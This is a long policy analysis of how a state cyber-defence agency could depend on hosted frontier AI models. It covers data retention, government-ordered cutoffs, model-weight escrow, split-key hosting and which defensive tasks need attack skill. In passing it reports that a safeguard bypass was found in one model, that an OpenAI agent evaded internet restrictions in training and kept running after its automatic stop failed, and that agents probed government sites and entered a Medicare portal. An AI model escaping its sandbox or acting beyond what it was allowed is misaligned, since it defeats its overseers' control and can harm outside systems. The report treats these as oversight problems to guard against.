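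The model can cause harm even without a hostile user. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards bring risks from both misuse and misalignment, meaning that they may pursue something the user didn't intend. It recommends running them in isolated environments without access to the open internet or sensitive systems, and encourages customers to use a mode that reviews an agent's riskier actions before the agent carries them out. For the CERT, this means giving the model a copy of the pump program in a laboratory and never connecting the model to the working pumps.

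### What the provider learns about its customer

A single upload may show the provider one unfixed flaw in the pumps. Over a year of uploads, the provider could learn where the country's weak spots are and which remain unfixed. Even if the provider has no wish to misuse this information, its records would attract spies, and its government might demand them.

This information can also have commercial value. Mediafax reports that Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told the BBC that Western technology firms help Ukraine partly out of altruism and partly because they get valuable data from an active war. He was speaking about firms in general and did not accuse OpenAI of exploiting Ukraine's data. A restraining state could still ask for better terms in return for its data.

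A contract can forbid the provider from keeping requests, using them for training or showing them to anyone else. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a promise not to retain requests or the model's answers after processing, for eligible business customers who connect their own software to its models. OpenAI also does not train on business customers' data unless they agree. Approval for Daybreak does not include zero data retention, so the CERT would have to arrange it separately.

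Deleting all user data makes misuse harder to notice. An interviewee in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* explains that an attacker can split a plan into small requests that each look like ordinary research and reveal an attack only when read together. Anthropic's rule of keeping data for 30 days leaves that evidence with the provider. It has since made plans to relax the rule by letting companies that don't allow retention store the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers.

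OpenAI previewed its own answer, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. Either the customer stores the requests and responses on its own infrastructure, or OpenAI stores them encrypted and the customer holds the keys. Automated systems look for suspicious patterns across related requests. If they find one, the customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives only its category and severity. By late November, OpenAI was telling customers with zero data retention, in its instructions for GPT-6 Cyber, to check that they had set up Private Safety Processing.

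This would protect the CERT's code from curious employees, and a spy who broke into OpenAI's storage would find at most an encrypted archive without its keys. But the model has to read the code to analyse it, so the customer must trust OpenAI to handle the code properly while the request is running. OpenAI could also learn, even from a bare alert, that a particular government was doing something close to an attack. If the alert is mistaken, the CERT may have to show OpenAI the confidential request to clear its name, or accept whatever restriction follows.

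The agreement could reduce the need for trust by letting outside experts chosen by both sides inspect how the provider handles requests and confirm that it deletes them. The recipient can also protect itself by removing passwords, network addresses and the names of facilities before uploading anything. Sending the program in small pieces would reveal even less, but the model would miss flaws that arise from how the pieces interact.

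European agencies are also preparing alternatives. Clubic reports that ENISA and CERT-EU are building their own testing platform with the European Commission's research centre. The EU is also testing Chinese open-weight models, according to *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models* (Chang, 2026). If the EU ran such a model on its own computers, it could examine sensitive code without showing it to an American or a Chinese provider. A CERT with its own computers could sensibly use the hosted model for widely used software, which outsiders can study anyway, and a local model for the pumps' software.

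## How a hosted service can be cut off, and by whom

On 12 June 2026, an order from the US government led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer. The order covered only foreign nationals, but the company could not quickly identify them. A restraining state's CERT that relied on either model for its daily work would have lost access that day, despite having done nothing wrong.

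### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to only a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. The order required Anthropic to suspend access for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It gave no details of the security concern, but it followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

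The order was an export control, and American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. That is presumably why the order restricted access by nationality rather than location. An internet address may show a user's location, but it doesn't show nationality. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

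| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public release | Release to a few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Government approves its return to selected US organisations |
| 30 June | Government lifts the controls | Government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Back worldwide on Anthropic's own services | Return to other partners still under discussion on the previous day |

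The first group to regain access to Mythos 5 included more than 100 companies and institutions, a source told Reuters (*US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, South China Morning Post, 2026). GovConWire describes them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

It is less clear when foreign partners got Mythos 5 back. A one-line update of 1 July says that access to both models had returned. The post below it, dated 30 June, says that Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more domestic and international partners, even with the controls lifted. At least one foreign agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September.

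The 19-day gap probably hurt defenders less than a later one would. Customers had used the new models for only three days, so few can have come to depend on them, and they could go back to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic apologised for the disruption but didn't estimate how much it harmed defenders. A CERT that had spent a year using a model to sort alerts and check patches would find a gap of the same length much harder, especially if attackers had a comparable model that could turn some patches into exploits within hours.

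### The arguments over the order

The administration feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries of concern could misuse powerful models. CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons (Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic's own claims partly support this fear. The company says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and that it is probably impossible to make any model's safeguards fully resistant to bypass. If officials believed that Fable 5's safeguards had failed, waiting for a full review before acting would have left the model open to the public.

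Anthropic replied that the reported bypass had exposed nothing dangerous. In its tests, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. It argued that if the government recalled models over findings this minor, nearly all new releases would stop. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic has a commercial interest in making these claims, but it says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

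Even if the government was right about the danger, the order was poorly suited to addressing it. A bypass works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. The Glasswing partners already had a version with fewer safeguards, so bypassing Fable 5's safeguards gave them little they lacked. A nationality rule makes more sense against foreign intelligence services, but their officers are unlikely to open accounts under their real names. The rule would mostly stop people who were honest about who they were, and a foreign CERT is one of the easiest customers to identify.

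Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", Paubox reports. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch" and saw it as a reason for the EU to secure AI of its own.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. With such checks, a provider could obey the next order without cutting off Americans, but this would also make the order easier to give. In June, American customers lost Fable 5 along with everyone else and had reason to press for its return. If only foreigners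 had lost it, Washington would probably have faced less pressure.

### Powers the Commerce Department kept

The Commerce Department conditionally lifted the controls. In a letter that Reuters saw and Sobhan describes, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate with it on protocols for these and future models. The department can reimpose the restrictions if the company fails to meet its commitments or if circumstances change. The second ground is very broad and might include a dispute with a recipient state, which has no way to contest that reading because it is not a party to the agreement.

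In its own post, Anthropic also promised to give designated government partners early access to models that matter for national security, show them its threat reports before publication, and notify officials of significant patterns of misuse. A foreign CERT's request for an exploit to test a fix could look like misuse, so a false alarm might reach the American government as well as the provider. An agreement between states could require the provider to tell the CERT if it reports such a request to the government, and to let the CERT explain the request.

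Providers' ordinary contracts offer little protection against a cutoff. A promise of 99.9% availability allows less than nine hours of downtime a year, and Fable 5 was unavailable for more than 400 hours, but commercial contracts usually excuse a supplier that obeys a government order. A recipient would need a promise from the frontier state itself, and even then it could complain only after the service had stopped.

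### Who else can stop the service

The CERT's access depends on a telecommunications network to carry its requests, a cloud company to run the model, a developer to supply it, and someone to pay for the service. The CERT loses the service if any one of them fails or withdraws, and there are precedents for each.

The developer can cut off a hosted service without an order from its government. In July 2024, OpenAI began blocking software developers in China and other places it does not support from connecting their software to its models. A developer may also change its terms, as OpenAI did when it removed some users from Daybreak Blue after a fault in its own checks.

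The home government can cut off a service by suspending a programme it pays for. In March 2025, after a public quarrel between Presidents Trump and Zelensky, the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images it supplied through a government system. Maxar, the American company that took many of the images, confirmed the suspension and said its other customer programmes had not changed. The United States restored access within days, after Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal.

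The satellite case is the closest precedent for a cutoff used as leverage, because a state at war lost access during a dispute over policy. Buying access instead of accepting it as a gift would help a state if a donor stopped paying, but the June order also cut off customers who had paid for Anthropic's models themselves. Ukraine kept the images it had already downloaded, as a CERT would keep its old reports and patches.

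Sanctions can lead to a cutoff that nobody admits to ordering. The United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in February 2025. By May, according to press reports, he had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but acknowledged that it was in contact with the court during the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. The press reports and Microsoft's statement can both be true if Khan lost his email account but the court kept its contract. American companies risk penalties for serving a person under sanctions, so the government need not tell them which account to close. If the head of a CERT came under sanctions, the agency could be in the same position.

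Cloud operators also enforce their own rules. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after press reports that the unit had used Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. The customer was part of an allied government, but Microsoft objected to how it used the service. A provider of defensive AI could justify a cutoff in the same way if it found a recipient attacking its neighbours. The recipient would want someone other than the provider to review the evidence before the service stopped.

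Network and payment companies have less control over any single service, but they can cut off a whole country's customers at once. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the American network operator Cogent stopped carrying traffic for its Russian customers. Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian operations the same month, so their cards from Russian banks stopped working for purchases abroad. Russia stayed online because it had other connections. A small state with only one undersea cable could lose access to a model hosted abroad if a ship's anchor accidentally cut the cable.

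A second network connection and payment in advance would deal with the network and payment risks fairly cheaply. A cutoff by the developer or its government is harder to guard against, because another cloud company can run the model only with their consent. The main attempts to change this are depositing the model with a third party and putting the hosting under joint control.

### American chips in other countries

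Computers moved abroad could still be subject to US controls. On 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department brought into force a rule on remote access to advanced AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule covers data centres anywhere in the world, including those of foreign companies. Anyone supplying covered chips needs a licence if they know that the data centre will give companies based in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100s, based on the chip's published speed.

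The requirement can also apply to chips already installed, if the data centre later begins serving such companies above the limit. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence, with a deadline in mid-February 2027, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). If a restraining state rented space in a neutral country's data centre that also served a large Chinese company, a refused licence could therefore disrupt the whole centre, including the state's service.

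The rule mainly concerns computing power, and a CERT outside the restricted countries could still send its pump software to a hosted model. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the provision that comes closest to controlling models. It also requires a licence when remote computing is used to train or supply models for entities tied to the restricted countries.

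Five other countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) face new licence requirements for the chips themselves. None is under an American arms embargo, and some might be candidates for a deal to forgo frontier development. Their CERTs could keep using a model hosted in the United States, but they would need American permission to import the advanced chips for a strong substitute at home.

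The same rule formally ended the Biden administration's diffusion rule, which had required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). The diffusion rule was restrictive, but a foreign government could read it and see the threshold. The June order went further in one way, by stopping people from using models whose weights they had never received, and it came in a letter without detailed reasons.

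The legal basis for controlling computing services is unsettled. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had previously told companies that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity. The department had also supported a bill to give it authority over that service. A court might narrow the new rule, or Congress might widen it. A state that signed a ten-year agreement on hosted defence would have to expect changes in either direction.

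### Suspension for safety

Developers also stop their own models when they lose confidence in the controls. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Inference means running a trained model, and tool use lets the model act through other software, for example by executing code. A CERT's review of the pump program would normally involve both, so the pause, as worded, could have covered Daybreak.

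OpenAI's 11-day training pause probably did not cut off Daybreak customers. When the pause ended on 1 October, OpenAI said that it had resumed reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and "internal inference", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, concerns research settings and distinguishes them from those in which customers use released models. OpenAI also announced its agreement with Ukraine on 23 September, during the pause. None of this evidence is a statement from OpenAI that Daybreak customers kept their access.

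The next suspension may affect customers. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge. If a fault were in the released model and not only in a training environment, the provider would have good reason to stop the hosted service too. The recipient should want the provider to have that power, since an agent that escapes its restrictions might do so inside the CERT's own network.

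Stopping an agent can also take longer than it should. In the September incident, monitoring flagged the agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours because the automatic stop had failed (Exame, *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet*, 2026). A CERT would do well to keep its own switch to disconnect the model from its laboratory.

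The pause helped defenders elsewhere. OpenAI tested its controls by having agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in the source code in February but had not released a new version, because nobody knew it was a security problem. They have since released one.

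A political cutoff and a safety suspension look the same to a waterworks that uses the service, at least on the first day. They differ in whom the provider stops serving and what would make it resume. OpenAI's pause was a safety suspension that applied to its own researchers and ended after repairs and testing. The June order falls somewhere between the two, because it had a security reason but sorted people by nationality and ended partly through commitments about future cooperation with Washington.

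A frontier state could use safety as a pretext for cutting off a recipient, so an agreement might allow immediate suspension only if the provider also stopped serving the same model to its own government. This would discourage pretexts because that government would lose access too. But the rule would be too strict for some real faults, such as a break-in at the one data centre that serves the recipient. In those cases, the provider could suspend the recipient alone for a few days, offer an older model in the meantime, and show the evidence to inspectors whom both sides trust.

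### Worse service without a cutoff

A frontier state or a provider can also weaken a service without shutting it off. Fable 5 came back with a new safety classifier, which blocked the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic notifies the user of each block and passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. A CERT with nominally full access could therefore still get many of its answers from a weaker model.

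A provider can also reduce how much customers may use a service. Through 7 July, several of Anthropic's subscription plans included Fable 5 for up to half of their weekly usage limits, and after that customers needed usage credits. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, though existing subscribers kept theirs, because heavy use of Astra had left it short of computing power (Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Neither limit was related to foreign policy, but a shortage forces a provider to choose whom to serve first. During a worldwide cyberattack, it might well put its own country's hospitals ahead of those a foreign CERT protects.

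New models may also arrive late. In June, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and gave access only to a small group of vetted partners, whose details it shared with the authorities. Defenders outside the group could fall behind even if they kept all the access they already had, as could a state with only Daybreak Blue. A recipient could ask to get each new model on the same day as the provider's domestic customers in the same tier, and it would be easy to check whether the provider had done this.

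A decline in a hosted model's quality is harder to notice than the loss of the model. To detect a decline, the CERT could keep a private set of programs with known flaws and run the model on them every month. Suppose the set has 200 programs and the model normally finds the flaw in 70% of them, or 140. If the results are independent, the monthly total has a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 6.5. A total of 120 would be about three standard deviations low, which would happen by chance roughly once in a thousand months. With only 20 programs, the same proportional fall would be from 14 to 12, which the CERT could not distinguish from chance.

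The test has two weaknesses. A dishonest provider could learn to recognise the programs after seeing them a few times, so the CERT would have to keep replacing some of them. The CERT also couldn't tell from the test whether a real decline was caused by a stricter classifier, a shortage of chips, an instruction from the provider's government or something else. It could narrow this down by asking an agency in another country to run the same programs on the same day. If both totals fell, the provider had probably changed the service for everyone. If only one fell, the CERT could ask why the two countries' results differed.

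## Escrow and multilateral hosting as protection against a cutoff

A CERT can measure a decline in its hosted model's performance, but it needs a fallback in case the provider or the provider's government stops the service. Under escrow, the provider deposits a copy of the model with a third party, which releases it to the recipient if agreed events happen. Under multilateral hosting, several states control the machines that run the model, so no single state can switch it off.

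### How software escrow works

A hospital that buys a records program usually doesn't get the source code. If the maker goes bankrupt, the hospital can keep using the program but can't repair it. Under an escrow contract, the maker deposits the source code with an escrow agent, along with instructions for building the program, a list of the other software it requires, and documentation. The maker updates the deposit whenever it releases a new version.

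The agent tests the deposit because one missing file could make it useless. A basic test checks that the files open and match the maker's list. In a full test, engineers build the program on a clean computer and compare it with the version the hospital uses. Only the full test would show that the maker had left a necessary file off the list.

The contract names the events that entitle the customer to a release, such as the maker's bankruptcy or the end of support. The customer reports the event, and the agent tells the maker, who typically has a week or two to object. If the maker objects, the agent keeps the deposit until an arbitrator or a court decides. The customer may use released code to maintain its own copy but may not sell it.

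The hospital can wait months for a ruling because its program still runs, but a CERT in the same dispute would have no model at all. An agreement on defensive AI would therefore need a trigger that is easy to check, such as 72 hours without service. Releasing the weights before the dispute is settled would be too risky for the provider, since nobody can reliably take them back. Instead, the escrow agent could run the model on its own computers and answer the CERT's queries until the arbitrator decides, without handing over the weights.

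### What a model deposit needs besides the weights

| Also needed | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Serving code, which loads the weights onto chips and handles requests | Engineers have to write a substitute, which may be slow or give worse answers |
| Tools that let the model run programs | The model can read the pump software but can't test it |
| Safety classifiers | The model runs without the provider's screening |
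| Documentation and past test results | Nobody can tell whether the model works as well as it did before |
| Chips, electricity and network connections | The weights stay on a disk |
| Staff who have run the model before | The first attempt takes place during the emergency |

Storing a model's weights costs much less than keeping the chips to run it. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on an ordinary disk. Running it would take at least 13 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, and more to serve many users at once. Leaving those chips idle for years would be wasteful, so the escrow agent could rent them out on condition that it can reclaim them within a day.

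A realistic test would start the model with no connection to the provider, in case the serving code depends on one of the provider's computers. The escrow agent could then test the model on the CERT's 200 programs with known flaws. If the hosted model finds 140 of the flaws in the same week that the deposited one finds 95, the deposit is incomplete or the provider has handed over a weaker model.

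### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

The closest working precedent for such a deposit is a reserve of nuclear fuel in eastern Kazakhstan. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, keeps 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride there, at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant. Low-enriched uranium can power a reactor but is not concentrated enough for a bomb. However, a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so other states want as few of these plants as possible. A country that can count on the reserve has less reason to build its own enrichment plant.

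Donors paid for the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-governmental organisation, the investor Warren Buffett gave $50 million through the organisation, and the United States committed $49.54 million. Al Bayan's *بنك الوقود النووي في كازخستان.. هل يصبح المحطة الختامية لليورانيوم الإيراني؟* lists about $32 million from the European Union, $10 million each from the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait, $5 million from Norway and $400,000 from Kazakhstan. Buffett made his gift in 2006 on condition that states add $100 million. The IAEA's board approved the bank in 2010, and the first uranium arrived in 2019.

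The IAEA owns and controls the uranium in the Kazakh fuel bank, while Kazakh authorities are responsible for its safety and security. Russia has a similar reserve at Angarsk, but Russia owns that one, as The Diplomat (2019) points out. A state that had quarrelled with Moscow would have more reason to trust the Kazakh bank. But the bank is not wholly independent of Russia. A Russian plant enriched the uranium in 28 of its 60 cylinders, according to the IAEA. The agency also needed transit agreements to move fuel through neighbouring countries, and has one each with Russia and China.

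A state may draw on the bank only as a last resort. The IAEA sets five conditions:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of fuel to a nuclear power plant.
- The state can't get fuel on the market, from another state or by any other means.
- The agency's latest report on the state found no diversion of declared nuclear material.
- The agency's board is not considering any problem with inspections there.
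- The state has a comprehensive inspection agreement that will cover the fuel.

The state must also pay the full cost of restocking and use the uranium only as power-reactor fuel. It may not enrich the uranium further or pass it on without the agency's consent.

The director general decides whether a request meets these conditions, so a powerful member can't veto it. But members of the board might block a request indirectly by keeping an inspection problem on the agenda. Nobody knows how well the procedure would withstand such pressure, because the bank has apparently never released any fuel. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports that, according to the plant, no one had requested any.

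The bank also shows that inspectors can check a deposit regularly without much disruption. They once had to empty a cylinder to test it for leaks. *Безопасность, не вызывающая сомнений* (Вологодская, 2026) reports that specialists checked all 60 cylinders with ultrasound instead in 2023 and 2024.

### Where a model differs from uranium

The inspectors check the cylinders because the uranium inside hardly changes. Fuel delivered in 2019 still works in a reactor today, whereas GPT-2, OpenAI's leading model that year, would be useless to a CERT. A deposited model needs regular replacement, so the deposit depends on the cooperation of the provider whose withdrawal it is meant to insure against.

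Reactor fuel is also used up, and the whole bank holds enough to fill one standard reactor once. Inspectors can weigh what remains. A state that receives a model's weights, however, can use them for any number of tasks and make copies that inspectors cannot count. Supplying another copy costs the provider nothing, but one improper release could do permanent damage.

The last-resort rule would need changing too. A state can almost always download some open-weight model, so a strict arbitrator might never accept that the state had no other source. A better test would be whether the state can get a model that does about as well on the CERT's programs.

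The nuclear fuel bank is a good model for the ownership of a deposit and the conditions for releasing it, but it gives little evidence about whether states would forgo frontier AI in return for one. The bank doesn't require states to give up enrichment, and the IAEA describes it as consistent with their right to develop peaceful nuclear energy.

### Weights in a neutral vault

In the simplest design, which copies the bank, the frontier state first grants an export licence covering both the deposit and any later release. The provider delivers the encrypted model to an agent in a third country for testing, and sends the agent each new version within, say, 30 days of its launch. If the service stops for 72 hours, the CERT files a claim. The agent checks the claim by sending the service a few requests, runs the model during any dispute, and hands over the weights if the CERT wins.

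This would be fairly cheap, and the recipient would depend on the agent only in an emergency. But a vault with several companies' best models would be a prime target for spies, and one corrupt employee with the decryption key could leak them. A successful claim also gives the recipient the weights permanently. The next design is meant to avoid both problems.

### Five keyholders, any three of whom can act

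The provider can encrypt the weights, store copies in several countries and divide the decryption key among several parties. The usual method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola:

f(x) = k + ax + bx²

Here k is the key, and a and b are random numbers that nobody keeps. Each of five holders gets one point on the curve. If k is 42, a is 5 and b is 3, the five shares are 50, 64, 84, 110 and 142. The first three holders can recover the key, since 3 × 50 − 3 × 64 + 84 = 42. Two holders can't, because parabolas through their two points can have any value of k. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a share's size reveals nothing about the key.

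The holders of the key shares might be the frontier state, the restraining state, two other states and an international agency. Before the model starts, a machine in one of the host countries proves which software it is running. Three of the five holders then send their shares directly to a protected part of the machine, which rebuilds the key and decrypts the weights. The operators never see the key. The restraining state needs two allies to start the model, and the frontier state needs two to prevent a start.

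Stopping the model needs its own rule, because a machine that already has the key can keep running the model without the holders' approval. One option is to make the machine delete the key every 30 days and require three new approvals. Any three holders can then stop the service by refusing, but also by failing to answer. The other option is to have the machine shut down only when it receives three signed stop orders. The service then continues if the holders are silent, which suits a hospital during a war but is dangerous if the model is malfunctioning. A sensible compromise would be a long renewal period, perhaps 90 days, with stop orders for emergencies.

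Requiring more approvals lowers the risk of misuse but raises the risk of a cutoff. Suppose that each holder has a 10% chance a year of wrongly refusing and a 10% chance of wrongly approving, perhaps because someone has stolen its share, and that holders fail independently.

| Approvals needed | Chance of a wrongful cutoff | Chance of a wrongful start |
|---|---|---|
| One holder alone | 10% | 10% |
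| 2 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |

A three-of-five arrangement reduces both risks about twelvefold, but the benefit disappears if one government can pressure three of the holders. A state worried about Washington should therefore not accept three close American allies as holders. The hosting sites also need spare capacity. If three countries share the work equally and one drops out, each of the other two must do half of it instead of a third, so the three sites together need one and a half times the capacity that the recipients normally use.

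Several of these parts already exist. ICANN, the California-based body that coordinates internet addresses, requires at least three of seven trusted people to unlock the key that protects the top level of the address system. Nvidia has offered encrypted computing on its AI chips since the H100. This feature is designed to keep a computer's owner from reading a model's weights while they are in use, and it lets the chip produce a signed report of its own state.

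The protection is weaker against someone who can open the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, and showed that the attack could also undermine Nvidia's protection. Split control built into AI chips is still a proposal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists chips that would begin a large training run only after every party had approved it among the features that still need research and development. No group of states is publicly known to run a frontier model under a split key.

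### A jointly owned operator

States could also run the service themselves through a joint organisation. They would agree on a treaty and voting rules, pay for the chips, license models from one or more developers, and hire staff to serve every member. Three proposals for sharing AI come close to this, though none was written mainly to protect a state that forgoes frontier development from a cutoff.

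Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies jointly train frontier models and share access in one of two ways. Users in member states could send requests to a central service, or the project could transfer the weights to licensed organisations in each country, which would adapt the model and serve local users. He compares the second route to shipping reactor fuel from a central enrichment plant to monitored power stations. Inspectors would have to stop the licensed organisations from copying the weights or training dangerous abilities into the model.

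Central hosting keeps the weights safer but leaves members exposed to a cutoff. Belfield would put the computers in the United States and expects the American government to make the main decisions after consulting the others. Local hosting would survive a broken connection. But Belfield discusses another chip feature that would slow or stop any chip without a regularly renewed certificate, and whoever issued the certificates could use it to cut off the service.

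*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries with strong AI research but too little computing power should jointly develop frontier models. Development would take place at a few core facilities, and members would have guaranteed access, though the blueprint leaves open whether this would be through licences, a central service or published models. It makes a good argument for joint control, which is that members with different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold the technology altogether. Joint control gives a single unpopular member weaker protection, because the others might well agree to exclude it.

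A state that has promised to forgo frontier development could not join this project as written, because the project aims to build frontier AI. It could join a version that only ran other developers' models. That version would also be much cheaper because it would avoid training costs, which Abecassis and colleagues project will reach $6.6 billion for a leading run by 2028. But its members would then depend on outside developers for models, in addition to the dependence on American chips that the blueprint already acknowledges.

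The Frontier AI Collaborative described in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) fits the bargain best. It would acquire or develop advanced AI and distribute it, and states could earn membership by accepting limits such as restrictions on military AI. Ho and colleagues cite the uranium bank as one inspiration, and their examples of protective uses include fixing flaws in critical infrastructure. They also recognize that a system strong enough to protect members may be dangerous to spread, which is the main difficulty. They suggest restricting the movement of weights and excluding states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, but consider it unclear whether the Collaborative could balance access against this danger.

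### What happened to Swift's customers

A jointly owned body still has to obey the law of the country where it is based. Swift, the cooperative whose network banks use to send each other payment instructions, belongs to its member institutions and is based in Belgium. In March 2012, the European Union prohibited providing this kind of service to Iranian banks it had sanctioned, and Swift disconnected them. Many returned in 2016, after the nuclear deal with Iran took effect. In March 2022, Swift disconnected seven Russian banks after another EU decision. Its members in other countries could not keep either group connected.

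A state can also put pressure on a body headquartered elsewhere. In November 2018, after the United States restored its sanctions on Iran, Swift again suspended some Iranian banks, although the EU had not restored its own sanctions. Swift said it did this to protect the stability of the financial system. The United States had considerable leverage because American banks are important users of the network and Swift has a data centre in the country.

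An AI operator could get more protection than Swift has by becoming an international organisation, like the IAEA, with a treaty that forbids the host state from entering its premises or seizing its property. The treaty would also need to exempt its services from sanctions. Even then, immunity would not oblige a foreign company to sell the operator chips or supply it with the next model.

### Four hard cases

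The home state might forbid the export before the provider deposits the model, in which case none of the designs could supply it. The June 2026 order against foreign access to Anthropic's newest models could have blocked a foreign escrow agent as easily as a foreign customer. An agreement could require the provider to deposit each model before offering it to any customer, but a government that wanted to stop the export could delay the launch too. A joint operator with suppliers in both the United States and China would cope best, because it could switch to the other country's model. The vault and the split-key service would still have the previous version.

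If the host state seizes the machines, the vault may lose everything, because local authorities can order the escrow agent to hand over the key. If the keys are split, the authorities get encrypted disks and perhaps one running machine that they can try to break into, while the sites in other countries keep operating. A joint operator is safe only if it has also spread its machines and keys across countries, so states would do well to combine joint operation with split keys.

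In every design, if the supplier stops updating the model, the recipient keeps a working copy but gradually loses protection as attackers' models improve. A joint operator could hire engineers to retrain the model on newly discovered flaws. To keep up for long, they would need the developer's training methods and much more computing power, and the recipient state would then be taking part in something close to the frontier development it had renounced. A safer remedy is to let the operator replace the supplier, under a contract that requires the old supplier to keep providing its model until the new supplier is ready.

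The recipient might also break its promise and still claim release. The uranium bank handles this by making a clean inspection record a condition of supply, and an agreement on AI models could do the same. The frontier state could then block a valid claim with a false accusation, so independent inspectors should rule within a fixed time. The escrow agent would run the model until they do. But a recipient that planned to cheat would claim the weights before starting its forbidden project, when it would be too late to withhold them. A split-key service would still need three holders to renew its key, so they could end the service once inspectors found the violation.

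## Whether a cyber model can be built to defend but not attack

Model deposits need strict release rules because whoever gets the weights could use them to attack. A model that could only defend would need far fewer conditions, and a frontier state could give it away. Whether anyone can build such a model depends on the task, because some defensive work requires almost no skill at attacking and some requires a great deal.

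### From sorting alerts to patching flaws

| Task | Attack skill it needs | What an attacker could do with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting alerts | Recognising the traces that attacks leave | Learn which actions raise an alarm |
| Writing detection signatures | Understanding a malicious program that already exists | Test whether his own program escapes detection |
| Hardening settings | Knowing which settings attackers exploit | Guess what careless owners leave open |
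| Rewriting code in safer languages | None directly, but a lot of programming skill | Little, if the tool only translates |
| Finding flaws | Seeing how an input could break a program | Search other people's software |
| Proving flaws | Building an input that triggers the flaw | Use the input, or develop it into a full exploit |
| Patching flaws | Understanding the cause, and usually a proof to test the fix | Learn from the fix where the flaw was |

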